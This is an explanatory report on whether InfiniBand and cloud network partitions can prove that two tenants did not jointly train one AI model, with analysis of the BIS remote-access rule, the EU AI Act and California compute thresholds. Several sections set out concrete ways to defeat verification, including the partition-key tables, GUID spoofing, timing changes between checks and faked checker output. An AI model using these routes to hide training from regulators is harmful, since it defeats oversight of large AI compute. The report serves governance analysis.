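# Network partitioning in shared AI clouds: can it be attested that separate tenants were not training one model?

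## What a network partition would have to prove

A network partition is a set of network ports that may exchange traffic only with one another. Operators of AI clouds rent out accelerators, the specialised chips on which developers train and run large models. They rely on partitions to serve many customers, called tenants, from one physical network. Two tenants often share the same switches and cables, and only configuration entries in the memory of switches and network cards keep them apart. The operator's software writes these entries when a tenant arrives and removes them when the tenant leaves.

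Those entries could interest people other than the tenants. A regulator, auditor or foreign government (a "verifier" in the literature) may want to know whether two customers each trained their own model or pooled their accelerators to train a single, larger one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) notes that a cloud provider may want to show that nobody is using its chips for a large unreported training run, and lists how to show this as an unsolved problem. Even if an operator can prove to a verifier that its partition settings keep two tenants apart, showing that they did not train together takes a good deal more, and much of that lies outside the switch.

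### The three networks

Oracle, which rents out large clusters of NVIDIA accelerators, distinguishes three networks in such a cluster. The front-end (or north-south) network connects servers to storage, to the operator's other services and, where the tenant needs it, to the internet. The back-end (or east-west) network connects servers to each other. It carries remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card in one machine reads or writes another machine's memory, including accelerator memory, while largely bypassing the processors at both ends. The third network, NVLink in NVIDIA's case, connects accelerators within one server or across a few servers and lets one chip load from and store to another chip's memory directly.

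Tenant partitions matter most on the back-end network. Meta (2024) describes how its own began as a few racks of accelerators connected to one central switch and outgrew that design. The later design has a leaf switch in every rack and a spine layer connecting the leaf switches, so any rack can reach any other. This network is called a fabric, and its wiring does not reflect which tenant rents which hardware.

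Oracle's tenants rent whole servers ("bare metal") and have root access to them, so Oracle cannot rely on software on the server to keep a tenant within its partition. It enforces the partition in the firmware of the network card and in the switch at the other end of the cable. On Oracle's InfiniBand fabric, both check a partition label in every packet.

In this example, tenants A and B each rent 512 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, in 64 servers of eight. All 128 servers share one back-end fabric. The operator has put A's ports in one partition and B's in another, and a verifier wants to know whether the tenants did one training run on all 1,024 accelerators or two unrelated jobs on 512 each.

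### Why joint training needs a connection

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, in small steps. In a very common arrangement, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. Each copy produces a gradient, a list with one value per parameter that indicates which way to adjust it. The groups then combine their gradients, and all copies take the same step. Without this exchange, the copies would become different models. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate the traffic in *The Life of a Token*. At two bytes per value, the gradient of a model with P parameters takes up 2P bytes, about as much as the model itself. In ring all-reduce, a standard method of combining gradients, each of p participants sends 2(p − 1)/p times that amount at every step. If A and B were two participants training a 70-billion-parameter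 model, each would have to send the other 140 gigabytes per step.

Developers also divide up the model. They can place successive layers on different accelerators, each passing intermediate results to the next, or they can split single layers, which requires several exchanges within every layer. According to Avesani and colleagues, engineers usually keep split-layer traffic inside one server, on the fast interconnect, and let gradients and layer-to-layer results cross between servers. Cutting the back-end network between A and B would therefore stop the traffic that ordinary joint training depends on. It would do less against low-communication methods, which synchronise far less often.

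### How attestation works

Attestation lets a device prove its identity and state to someone who does not trust its owner. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes the general scheme. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical specifications.

The verifier first sends the device a nonce, an unpredictable single-use number. A protected component of the device, isolated from the software being checked, then computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the firmware does. It signs the hash and the nonce together with a secret key that only it can access. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple version as H = MAC_K(Chal ‖ AR). The reply H is a fingerprint, computed with the secret key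 K, of the nonce Chal joined to AR, the contents of the memory region being checked. Because the reply depends on the nonce, the device's owner cannot reuse an old one.

Next, the verifier must check whose key produced the signature. It starts with the manufacturer's certificate for that key and follows the chain, which may include further certificates, to a root key it already holds. Finally, it compares the measurements with reference values, which are fingerprints the manufacturer publishes for firmware it considers good. If everything matches, a genuine device held that firmware when it signed.

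Commercial services already do this for accelerators. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a client program that collects evidence from the chip, a service that supplies signed "golden" measurements, a second that compares the evidence with those measurements, and a third that checks whether the certificate behind the measurements is still valid. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* explains that the check fails if the nonce doesn't match or the certificate chain is broken.

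The scheme shifts trust but doesn't eliminate it. Each layer of software measures the layer above it. Read-only code measures the bootloader, which measures the operating system. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for that layer. A foreign government checking a cloud that runs on American hardware may consider this a large concession.

A partition also involves many devices. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large router with several slots, each of which produces its own evidence. A main slot collects the evidence and adds a statement about how the parts fit together, and the verifier has to assess all of it before trusting the router. The fabric under A and B poses a harder version of the same problem because it has hundreds of cards and switches, and the operator can change its layout by moving a cable.

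### Who might be lying

Cloud security usually protects tenants from one another. Oracle, for example, plans for a tenant who forges hardware identifiers, impersonates the network's management software or floods it with requests, and its defences are for the other tenants, who want to be isolated. Attestation in clouds more often checks the provider. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) starts from a customer who rents an accelerator, sees a model name, a region and a price, and cannot inspect the machine to verify that the listing is accurate.

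In both situations, someone on the inside wants the separation, or the true answer, and will complain if they discover a failure. If A and B are training a model together, neither will complain. A's engineers would normally report stray traffic from B to the operator within the hour, but in this case they want to receive it.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, draws on a RAND report to note that the protections on current accelerators were developed for multi-tenant clouds and do not defend the chip against physical attack. How much this weakness matters to a verifier depends on who is cheating.

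Suppose A and B are dishonest and the operator is honest. The operator can then be a great help to the verifier, because it controls the switches, keeps logs and has no reason to doctor them. The tenants can try to break the isolation from inside their servers, as Oracle's engineers anticipated, or look for a permitted route around it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that providers can check a customer's identity and can probably tell large-scale training from other workloads using data they already have, but largely cannot verify the details without looking at confidential code or data. An honest operator could thus report that A and B are both training without knowing whether they are training the same model. A partition would give it some evidence on that question.

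A dishonest operator with innocent tenants might promise a separation that it never configured, or record accelerators as assigned to A and B while running its own training on them. The tenants offer some protection, since A would presumably notice missing machines, but the operator writes the settings, maintains the inventory and controls access to the building. Physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, as Birkholz and colleagues observe, and a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but distrust the same model on someone else's. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) requires that the party under scrutiny have no way to tamper with the evidence as it is created. An operator's own logs and configuration files do not meet that requirement.

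If the operator and both tenants collude, nobody inside the data centre has a reason to reveal it. The operator can join the partitions on request, edit the inventory to match and run a cable between two racks. A verifier who wants to rely on a partition between rival states has to plan for this case.

An attacker's skill and money matter as well as intent. Ansari separates commercial cheats, who mostly modify firmware or reshape workloads, from well-funded groups capable of selective physical attacks and from states with laboratories that can rewire a chip. He is reassured that laboratory attacks do not scale to thousands of chips, and argues that hardware need only make tampering expensive and leave traces of it. This is less reassuring for networks, because someone can join A to B by altering a handful of switches and cards, without changing any of the 1,024 accelerators.

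### The six conditions

"No joint training took place" is a negative claim, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain why those are hard to verify. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it. To prove that it lacks one, it has to supply enough evidence to rule out all the places where the capability might be hiding. A partition attestation is a positive claim about certain settings on certain devices at a certain moment. The negative claim follows from it only if six things hold:

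1. The verifier has a complete account of the accelerators and the links between them.
2. The devices that enforce the partition run known firmware.
3. The partition settings in force are the ones the operator claims.
4. They stayed that way for the whole period in question.
5. No other path between the tenants could carry joint training.
6. The tenants are separate parties.

All six are open if the operator is dishonest, but an honest operator's records can largely settle the first four, leaving the last two as the difficult ones.

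The inventory of devices would first have to be complete. An operator could list tenant A's 64 servers and tenant B's 64 but leave out another 16 on the same fabric whose ports belong to both partitions. A's gradients could then travel through the unlisted servers to B. Every listed device would pass its check, and the verifier would never challenge the other 16 because they aren't in the inventory. A genuine device can also be the wrong one. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

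Accounting for computing power is a partial remedy for accelerators. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so the more of it declared activities account for, the less remains for undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) turns this into a procedure in which operators show what their chips were doing, partly by re-running some of the work, and the verifier subtracts the total from what the chips could have done. The result is imprecise because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25, and an outsider has to decide whether to believe that repeated calculations explain the difference.

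Links are harder to account for, because cables are cheap and nobody registers them. Oracle keeps a file describing every link in its InfiniBand fabric, including hardware identifiers collected during rack testing at the factory. Its management software disables any link that deviates from the file. This is close to the list a verifier would want, but Oracle writes it and is also the operator being verified.

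The second condition fails if a switch runs altered firmware that returns the correct partition table on request but forwards every packet anyway. Attestation handles this case well because the altered firmware has a different hash. Oracle's network cards also reject firmware without a valid signature, which stops a tenant with root access from installing its own version.

Correct firmware, however, enforces whatever settings it is given. If all 1,024 of the tenants' ports are in a single partition, every switch will pass a firmware check while carrying A's gradients to B. The attestation therefore has to cover the partition table as well as the firmware. The general scheme described by Birkholz and colleagues allows evidence to include configuration data, but a device's manufacturer has to have provided for it. Reference values are also less help here. A manufacturer can publish the right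 hash for its firmware, but not for the partition table, because it doesn't know which ports A is renting this month.

The fourth condition is that the partitions stay separate between checks. If the verifier checks the switches every day at noon, the operator can join the two partitions at 12:05 p.m. and separate them at 11:55 a.m. the next day. Each report would be true, yet A and B would train together for 23 hours and 50 minutes out of 24. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues study this gap between time of check and time of use in small embedded devices, such as electricity sensors whose owner restores the proper software just before each inspection. Surprise inspections do not necessarily help, because the request arrives over a channel that the unauthorized software can monitor. Having the device measure itself constantly would close the gap, but the computing time this takes could crowd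 out the device's real work.

Their solution is a small piece of hardware that records when the program memory last changed and includes that time in the signed report, so the verifier knows how long the memory has been in its present state. They built it for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory. In a cloud, partition tables change legitimately whenever a tenant comes or goes, so the verifier would learn very little about A and B from the date of the last change. It would need a full history that the operator could not edit.

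Even a partition that holds perfectly covers only one of the three networks. A could write its gradients to a storage account on the front-end network, and B could read them from there. Whether that would be fast enough depends on how much traffic joint training needs, so the fifth condition depends partly on the training algorithm. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that developers will be able to train large models across separate data centres with minimal loss of efficiency. If so, a partition of the back-end network alone proves very little about whether A and B trained one model, since they could do that even from two buildings connected only by an ordinary long-distance link.

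The sixth condition concerns who controls the tenants. Suppose one developer owns two shell companies, A and B. A trains a model for a month, an employee carries the weights out on a disk, and B continues training for another month. Both tenants have then contributed updates to one model without sending anything over the network between them. The disk is another path and so belongs under the fifth condition, but no verifier can close every path between people who share an office. Ansari discusses a related trick that he calls compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. In one theoretical calculation that he cites, a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate runs of 10^22. As remedies, he considers bank-style checks on who the customer is, who ultimately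 owns it and what it says it will use the machines for. These checks become much weaker when the customer spreads its work over several providers that do not share information.

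## Laws that count computing power by customer or by training run

Proof that A and B trained separately has legal value only where a law treats one shared training run differently from two separate ones. Some laws, such as a rule the United States adopted in November 2026, count the hardware a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it. Others, including laws in the European Union and California, count the operations that went into a single model.

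### The American rule on remote access

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, long restricted who could receive advanced chips but not who could rent them. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside the export rules. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in a third country.

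BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap by regulating the hardware rather than the rental contract. Under the new 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a country, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies, called "covered customers" here. Covered customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a US list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. A data centre that takes on covered customers after the chips arrive also needs a licence, and one that already served them has 90 days to obtain one.

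According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the volume becomes significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and it takes about 760 H100s to cross the threshold. Tenant A's 512 accelerators come to about 8.1 million TPP, and so do tenant B's. Each tenant is therefore well below the threshold unless the two are counted together, which gives about 16.2 million.

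### Whose computing power BIS adds up

If A and B are both covered customers with different owners, the operator's need for a licence depends on whether BIS adds their accelerators together. The wording does not settle this. In explaining the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. Similarly, Wiley Rein describes the threshold in terms of one entity, and Morrison Foerster in terms of companies. Morrison Foerster also names the mechanics of aggregation as a key issue on which industry should consider commenting. Industry can comment until 19 January 2027.

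The threshold describes a data centre and what it provides, so it seems more natural to read it as a total across all covered customers. A cautious operator will assume this larger total, though "aggregate" might only mean that BIS adds up the chips for each customer separately.

If BIS does add up all covered customers, a partition does not change the count. A and B can use the same 1,024 accelerators whether or not packets can pass between them, so the operator would need the same licence even with an attestation that met all six conditions. This fits the rule's purpose, which BIS (2026) presents as aligning remote access with the existing controls on physical shipments. Those controls depend on the recipient and the quantity, not on whether two recipients later work on one model.

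Separation matters more if BIS counts each customer alone. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" and computing power provided "to or for" a covered company. If B's accelerators trained A's model all year, BIS could argue that A had indirect access to all 16.2 million. It could make the same argument if only A were covered and B were, for example, a French company with no limit on how much it may rent. The table lists the possibilities.

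| Covered customers | What the tenants train | If BIS adds up covered customers | If BIS counts each customer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, different owners | Two models | 16.2 million, licence | 8.1 million each, no licence |
| A and B, different owners | One model | 16.2 million, licence | Arguably 16.2 million |
| A and B, same parent | Two models | 16.2 million, licence | 16.2 million if BIS treats subsidiaries as one customer |
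| Only A | Two models | 8.1 million, no licence | 8.1 million, no licence |
| Only A | One model, for A | Arguably 16.2 million | Arguably 16.2 million |

An honest operator would most want evidence of separation when only A is covered. In that case, one customer is some 250 H100s short of the threshold, and a second customer on the same fabric could make up the difference.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use to suggest products, creates a similar problem. Suppose A is a covered retailer and B is a covered developer of language models. The operator might ask BIS to leave A's 8.1 million out of the count, which would put the data centre below the threshold on either reading. BIS would need some confidence that A's machines were not helping to train B's language model. A partition would support that claim, but it would not show what A was running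 on its own side.

### Linked data centres

Putting A and B in different buildings would not necessarily keep an operator under the threshold. In Morrison Foerster's paraphrase of the rule, the 12 million applies at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", which are sites whose networks let them operate as one by pooling resources, spreading work among themselves and keeping copies of each other's data. A digital link can be enough for sites to count as linked.

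Facilities that closely match the definition are on the market. In October 2026 WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). Twelve strands of leased optical fibre join the sites, and customers see one logical pool of accelerators.

Network configuration can affect whether a licence is needed here. With A at one site and B at the other, the total is 16.2 million if the sites are linked. If they are not linked, each site has 8.1 million and needs no licence, even if BIS counts all covered customers together.

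However, a partition between the two tenants would probably not unlink the sites, because the definition is about facilities, and these would still share resources and balance workloads for other tenants. The operator would have to stop running the sites as one pool. That would be easier to demonstrate than a partition inside a building, since the verifier could concentrate on a few fibres between two sites instead of thousands of cables between racks. It is less clear how much connection the definition allows. Nearly all data centres have some digital link to others, and many copy data between sites as a backup without sharing computing work. If all the listed functions have to be present, an ordinary backup link should not count.

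Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. This would not separate two covered customers from each other.

### Thresholds for a single model

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether tenants trained one model together can affect a developer's obligations. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission. Unless the developer successfully argues that the model does not pose systemic risk, it must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

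Accelerators rarely reach their peak speed in training. At 40% utilization, A's 512 H100s perform about 2 × 10^17 operations per second:

512 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2.03 × 10^17

At this rate A needs about 570 days to reach 10^25 operations. With B's help it needs about 285.

Over a 300-day rental, the two tenants would produce two models of about 5.3 × 10^24 operations each if they worked separately, and the presumption would apply to neither. If they worked together, they would produce one model of about 1.05 × 10^25 operations, and the presumption would apply. Both cases involve the same accelerators and invoices, and roughly the same electricity bill. The developers also have a motive to present one run as two, which they lack under the American rule if BIS adds up their hardware.

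California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. The largest of these developers must also publish a safety framework. A and B are too small for the law to matter to them, since they would need almost eight years to reach the threshold even together. Two tenants with 15,000 H100s each would reach it in a little over three months together, but either would need more than six months alone.

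Both laws count everything that goes into the model, so a partition is weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests. California's total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes. If B continues training a model that A handed over on a disk, the operations from both tenants count toward one total, even though their networks were never connected.

The recitals of the EU's AI Act go further and count synthetic data generation, in which a developer uses one model to write training text for another. B could spend its 300 days writing text for A's model and pass it to A through any storage account. A trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) take up perhaps four terabytes, about as much data as the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model over 30 training steps. European law would then count some of B's computing power towards A's model, even though B contributed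 no gradients. Proof that A and B did no joint training would therefore not quite establish that A's model was below the threshold.

Neither law requires a cloud provider to supply evidence about its network. Developers calculate their own computing totals, and an attested partition would be relevant only if a regulator doubted those totals.

### The computing cluster of the 2023 executive order

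One American definition did refer to the network. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report large computing clusters to the government as well as large models. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, a cluster meant machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the definition still shows how partitions make it difficult to define a cluster in law.

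"Transitively" means that if machine 1 connects to machine 2, and machine 2 to machine 3, then 1 and 3 belong to the same cluster even without a direct link. At 16-bit precision it takes about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second, so A and B would have to be a hundred times larger for the definition to cover them together. If each rented 60,000 H100s, the operator would have one reportable cluster if the tenants are connected and none otherwise.

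A's and B's machines are physically connected through the leaf and spine switches, but they cannot exchange packets because the switches drop anything that A addresses to B. The order did not specify whether "connected" meant cabled together or able to exchange packets. Its use of a theoretical maximum suggests that the test was what the machines could do, not what they were doing at the time, and an operator can remove a partition without touching a cable. On that reading, a partition would not have split the cluster, and an attestation of the partition would have been irrelevant.

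Even if only permitted traffic counts, a shared server can link two tenants transitively. Suppose tenants A and B each have a 200 Gbit/s link to the same storage server. The server need not forward packets from A to B, and the partition between them can work perfectly. But A connects to the server and the server connects to B, so the two are transitively connected above the limit. Partitioning the back-end network would not be enough to split the cluster, because the operator would also have to give each tenant its own storage or slow the shared links.

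### Who is behind the two accounts

Under the American rule, a customer's ownership matters whether or not network partitioning does. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, for chip exports, the duty to obtain a licence depends on the customer's ultimate parent, even if the customer is based elsewhere. If A is a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen, it counts as a Chinese customer for this purpose. For sales of some chips to China itself, a rule BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026 also requires the recipient to screen for unauthorised remote users.

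The operator does not have to prove that A and B are unrelated. Its duty depends on "knowledge", which under the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability. BIS can infer knowledge if a company deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. A treaty verifier who suspects the operator would want much more evidence, but an honest operator can manage this standard, and could keep the partition's attestation in its compliance file with the ownership records.

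Those records might resemble the ones described in a Commerce Department proposal from January 2024, which would have required American cloud providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it logs in from. Providers would also have had to identify beneficial owners, the people who own at least a quarter of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. Such records would expose two shell companies that paid from one bank account or whose engineers logged in from one office. They would be less effective against five partners who each own a fifth of a company and conceal who controls it, or against a nominee who holds shares for somebody else. An operator that rents out whole servers cannot fill these gaps by reading the tenants' code, though it may notice that two supposedly unrelated customers start and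 stop their jobs within seconds of each other.

Even perfect ownership records would not show whether the tenants trained one model, because subsidiaries of one conglomerate may work independently and unrelated companies can contract to train a model together. Common ownership could determine whether the tenants' computing power is counted together under § 744.24, if BIS treats each corporate group as one customer. Under the European and Californian thresholds, it is only a reason to suspect joint training, because those laws count the operations that went into the model regardless of who paid for them.

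The operator is most likely to learn of such a contract when A and B ask it to connect their partitions. That request would be better evidence of a joint project than anything in the ownership file, and an operator that granted it without asking why could hardly claim to BIS afterwards that it did not know about the project. Tenants that want to hide a joint project will look for a way to exchange data without asking the operator.

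## InfiniBand partition keys in Oracle's cloud

InfiniBand is a networking standard from supercomputing, chosen for its speed. A packet crosses a switch in about 500 nanoseconds. Its designers assumed a single organisation whose users share a machine and do not attack each other. When Oracle introduced InfiniBand for its clusters of NVIDIA GB200 accelerators, it planned to give unrelated customers root access to servers on one shared fabric, and it found little public material on how to do so safely. Its engineers joined the InfiniBand Trade Association to read the specifications, questioned the hardware vendor about undocumented behaviour, tested their controls in a lab and then published the design in some detail. The GB200 is newer than the H100s that A and B rent, but partitions work the same way on both.

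### The key and the matching rule

Each data packet carries a 16-bit partition key, or P_Key, in its header. The lower 15 bits are the number of the partition, and the top bit gives the type of membership, 1 for full and 0 for limited. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, two ports may exchange packets if the lower 15 bits of their keys match and at least one of the ports is a full member. For keys a and b, both of these lines must hold:

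(a XOR b) AND 0x7FFF = 0

(a OR b) AND 0x8000 ≠ 0

The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits. The upper line holds when the two keys have the same lower 15 bits, and the lower line holds when at least one key has a top bit of 1. The key 0x8001 therefore means full membership of partition 1, and 0x0001 means limited membership of it.

Every port also belongs to a default partition, number 0x7FFF, because the network's management software has to reach all of them. If tenants were full members, they could all communicate with each other. Oracle therefore makes them limited members, with the key 0x7FFF, and the management software has the full-member key, 0xFFFF.

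Suppose the operator gives A's ports the key 0x8001 and B's ports the key 0x8002. Each port's table then has two entries, one for its tenant's partition and one for the default partition. No entry in A's tables matches one in B's, but the operator can change that in several ways.

| Change by the operator | Entry at A | Entry at B | Can A and B communicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0x8001 | 0x8002 | No, the partitions differ |
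| None | 0x7FFF | 0x7FFF | No, both are limited members |
| Adds a third key to both | 0x8003 | 0x8003 | Yes |
| Adds A's key to B's ports | 0x8001 | 0x8001 | Yes |
| Makes A a full member of the default partition | 0xFFFF | 0x7FFF | Yes |

With the third key in place, A's ports still hold 0x8001 and B's still hold 0x8002, so a verifier who asks only for each tenant's own key would get a true answer and miss the connection. If the operator instead adds A's key to B's ports, A's tables do not change. The operator can also make the ports full members of the default partition by flipping one bit in each table. The verifier therefore needs every entry in both tenants' tables, including the top bit, which marks full membership.

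It also needs the tables of everyone else on the fabric, since the standard lets a card belong to two partitions and a third server could act as a bridge. Even a perfect set of tables can't rule out a bridge through the server that runs the management software. The operator controls this server, and as a full member of the default partition it can always exchange packets with both A and B. If A and B used it to relay their 140-gigabyte gradients, it would need about 5.6 seconds per step to receive both through a 400 Gbit/s port, which would slow the training but not prevent it.

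### How the subnet manager fills the tables

The management software is the subnet manager, which discovers the switches and network cards, assigns their addresses, works out paths between them and writes their partition tables. On its Ethernet clusters, Oracle keeps the equivalent control systems off the network that tenants use. Oracle cannot do this with a subnet manager, which the InfiniBand specification requires to communicate with the cards over the fabric it manages.

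When a tenant creates a cluster, Oracle's cloud software picks an unused partition number. As it allocates servers to the cluster, it gives the subnet manager the GUIDs (64-bit identifiers) of their network cards. The subnet manager then writes the partition's key to a table on each card and to another on the switch port at the other end of the card's cable. With one card per accelerator, A and B have 1,024 cards between them, so a verifier would have to read 2,048 tables for these two tenants alone.

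Oracle's software also checks periodically that the subnet manager's records agree with its own. NVIDIA's Infra Controller, which operators use to assign servers to tenants, does something similar. By default, it compares the network with the tenants' configurations every 60 seconds, and again about a second after it makes a change. If a card holds a key from the program's pool that its tenant's configuration does not call for, the program removes the card from that partition. It also rejects a tenant's request to join another tenant's partition. If an employee connected A to B by mistake in the subnet manager's own interface, the connection would probably be gone a minute later.

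This is useful evidence if the operator is honest, but the program only checks whether the network matches the operator's own instructions. An operator that wants A and B connected can register them as one tenant, and the program will find no mismatch.

### Where the network checks the key

A program on one of A's servers selects an entry in the card's table by position, and the card inserts the key into the packet, so the program cannot write a key of its choice. The leaf switch compares that key with the entries for A's port and drops the packet if none matches. The switch next to the receiving server makes the same comparison before it delivers the packet, and the receiving card repeats it. A switch that drops a packet for this reason notifies the subnet manager, and Oracle has set up alerts so that its staff can investigate.

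Oracle describes the checks in the card and the switch as defence in depth. If tenants A and B are colluding, the switch checks matter more, because the tenants have root access to the servers that contain the cards but not to the switches.

The switch check is optional, though. According to NVIDIA, the subnet manager writes keys to the neighbouring switch port only "if switch partition enforcement is enabled". *Optional Configurations*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's InfiniBand management software, lists two enforcement settings among those an operator can change without restarting the subnet manager. A verifier with a full copy of the tables would still have to establish that the switches were using them.

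Partition keys also do not control all traffic on the fabric. The packets that the subnet manager uses to configure devices are exempt from the partition key check, so a tenant who could send them would not be confined to a partition. NVIDIA's SHARP feature also lets switches take over some of the servers' work by adding up data from many servers as it passes through. Separate keys protect the set-up of these aggregation jobs. A verifier would want a list of the jobs as well as the partition tables, because a switch that added A's gradients to B's would itself be performing the central operation of joint training.

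### Defences against tenants with root access

Partition membership depends on GUIDs, so the scheme fails if a card can report a false one. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes GUIDs as hard-coded and "nearly impossible" to fake, but Oracle found that a tenant with root access can change them. NVIDIA's security guide also warns that an untrusted card may report a false GUID, and it recommends the remedy Oracle uses.

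Without that remedy, the subnet manager cuts off both cards when two have the same GUID, so a malicious tenant could knock an innocent one off the network. If A and B were colluding, A could switch off a card and B could give that card's GUID to one of its own, leaving no duplicate to detect. The subnet manager would then put B's card in A's partition while the other seven cards in that server stayed in B's, so the server would bridge the two partitions.

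Oracle prevents both attacks with the static topology file, which lists every link in the fabric. A sample line in NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* specifies that port 26 of a particular switch should have an active link to port 1 of a particular device. If a different GUID appears at port 26, the subnet manager disables that port but not the one used by the GUID's rightful owner.

The tables are protected by management keys, 64-bit numbers that the subnet manager stores on each device. A device ignores any instruction to change its settings that does not include the right key. According to Oracle, most InfiniBand installations use one management key for the whole network, so anyone who learns it can reprogram every device. Oracle gives each switch and card its own key and replaces all the keys daily. According to NVIDIA's *Security Features*, its subnet manager generates such keys by applying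 the hash function SHA-512 to random data, the port's GUID and the type of key, then saves them in files on its own server. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends replacing the keys every 24 hours and allows replacement as often as every ten minutes.

The standard deliberately includes a weakness in the keys. A device that receives a wrong key reports it to the subnet manager and waits for an answer, by default for 60 seconds. If none comes, the device drops its protection so that a new subnet manager can take over from a broken one. A tenant might therefore try to take control of a device while the real subnet manager is down.

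For this situation, Oracle adds a firewall in the firmware of each tenant's card that stops the server from sending subnet management packets. Oracle locks the setting with a private key before it hands over the server, so root access is not enough to change it. Tenants can still send some other management packets, such as requests for information about the network. Oracle limits the rate of these packets to keep a tenant from overwhelming the subnet manager, and requires another key for sensitive requests.

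The firewall and the card's own partition check both depend on the firmware, so the cards accept only signed versions. Oracle designed all of these defences to protect against dishonest tenants, assuming an honest operator. A dishonest operator can get around each of them.

| Defence | What it stops dishonest tenants from doing | What a dishonest operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Static topology file | Giving a card another card's GUID | Rewrite the file or stop using it |
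| Management key for each device | Changing partition tables from their own servers | Use the keys, which its subnet manager stores |
| Firewall on management packets | Posing as the subnet manager, even while the real one is down | Unlock the setting with its private key |
| Signed firmware | Installing firmware that ignores the partition tables | Add a shared key, which genuine firmware will obey |

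Signed firmware comes closest to constraining the operator, at least if only the manufacturer can sign it. If the operator is dishonest and the tenants are innocent, the defences protect A from B but protect neither from the operator. If all three collude, the defences don't help, because they guard against attacks on the subnet manager and no one is attacking it.

### NVIDIA's security profiles and its checker

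Oracle's engineers built their defences from many separate settings. In 2026 NVIDIA introduced profiles that apply most of these settings together, which it estimates cuts setup time from hours or days to minutes. The profiles are part of Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), the program that operators of NVIDIA's InfiniBand networks use to run the subnet manager. The "General" profile is for single-tenant networks. "Bare Metal Cloud" separates tenants with partition keys, and "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" adds random management keys, limits on the rate of management packets and a list of the GUIDs that may act as subnet manager.

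According to the manual, NVIDIA leaves the cloud profiles off by default. The Bare Metal profile makes ports limited members of the default partition and checks that "all HCAs" (network cards) have the same partition key, which presumably means all the cards in one server. That check would catch a server with one card in A's partition and seven in B's. Under the secured profile, UFM will not start unless the operator has supplied a list of permitted subnet managers.

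NVIDIA also added a checker, Continuous Security Verification, which looks for configuration mistakes and gives the network a "Security Health Score". When another program calls the checker, it reads two of UFM's configuration files and returns a plain list of errors, warnings and remarks, according to NVIDIA's *IB Security Verification REST API*. In NVIDIA's example, it reports an error because management keys give no protection, and a warning because a port is a full member of the default partition.

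That warning concerns the one-bit change that would connect A to every port of B's. An operator who calls the checker this way would not see the warning by default, because the partition-key test is optional and the response contains only errors unless the operator asks for more. NVIDIA appears to take the underlying problem seriously, since its *Changes and New Features* announces a guard against adding a standby subnet manager to a partition in a way that could make it a full member of the management partition.

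The bigger difficulty for a verifier is that the checker reads files on the operator's server, and its interface does not support nonces or device signatures. An operator could therefore run the checker on a well-configured copy of its files and send the verifier the result.

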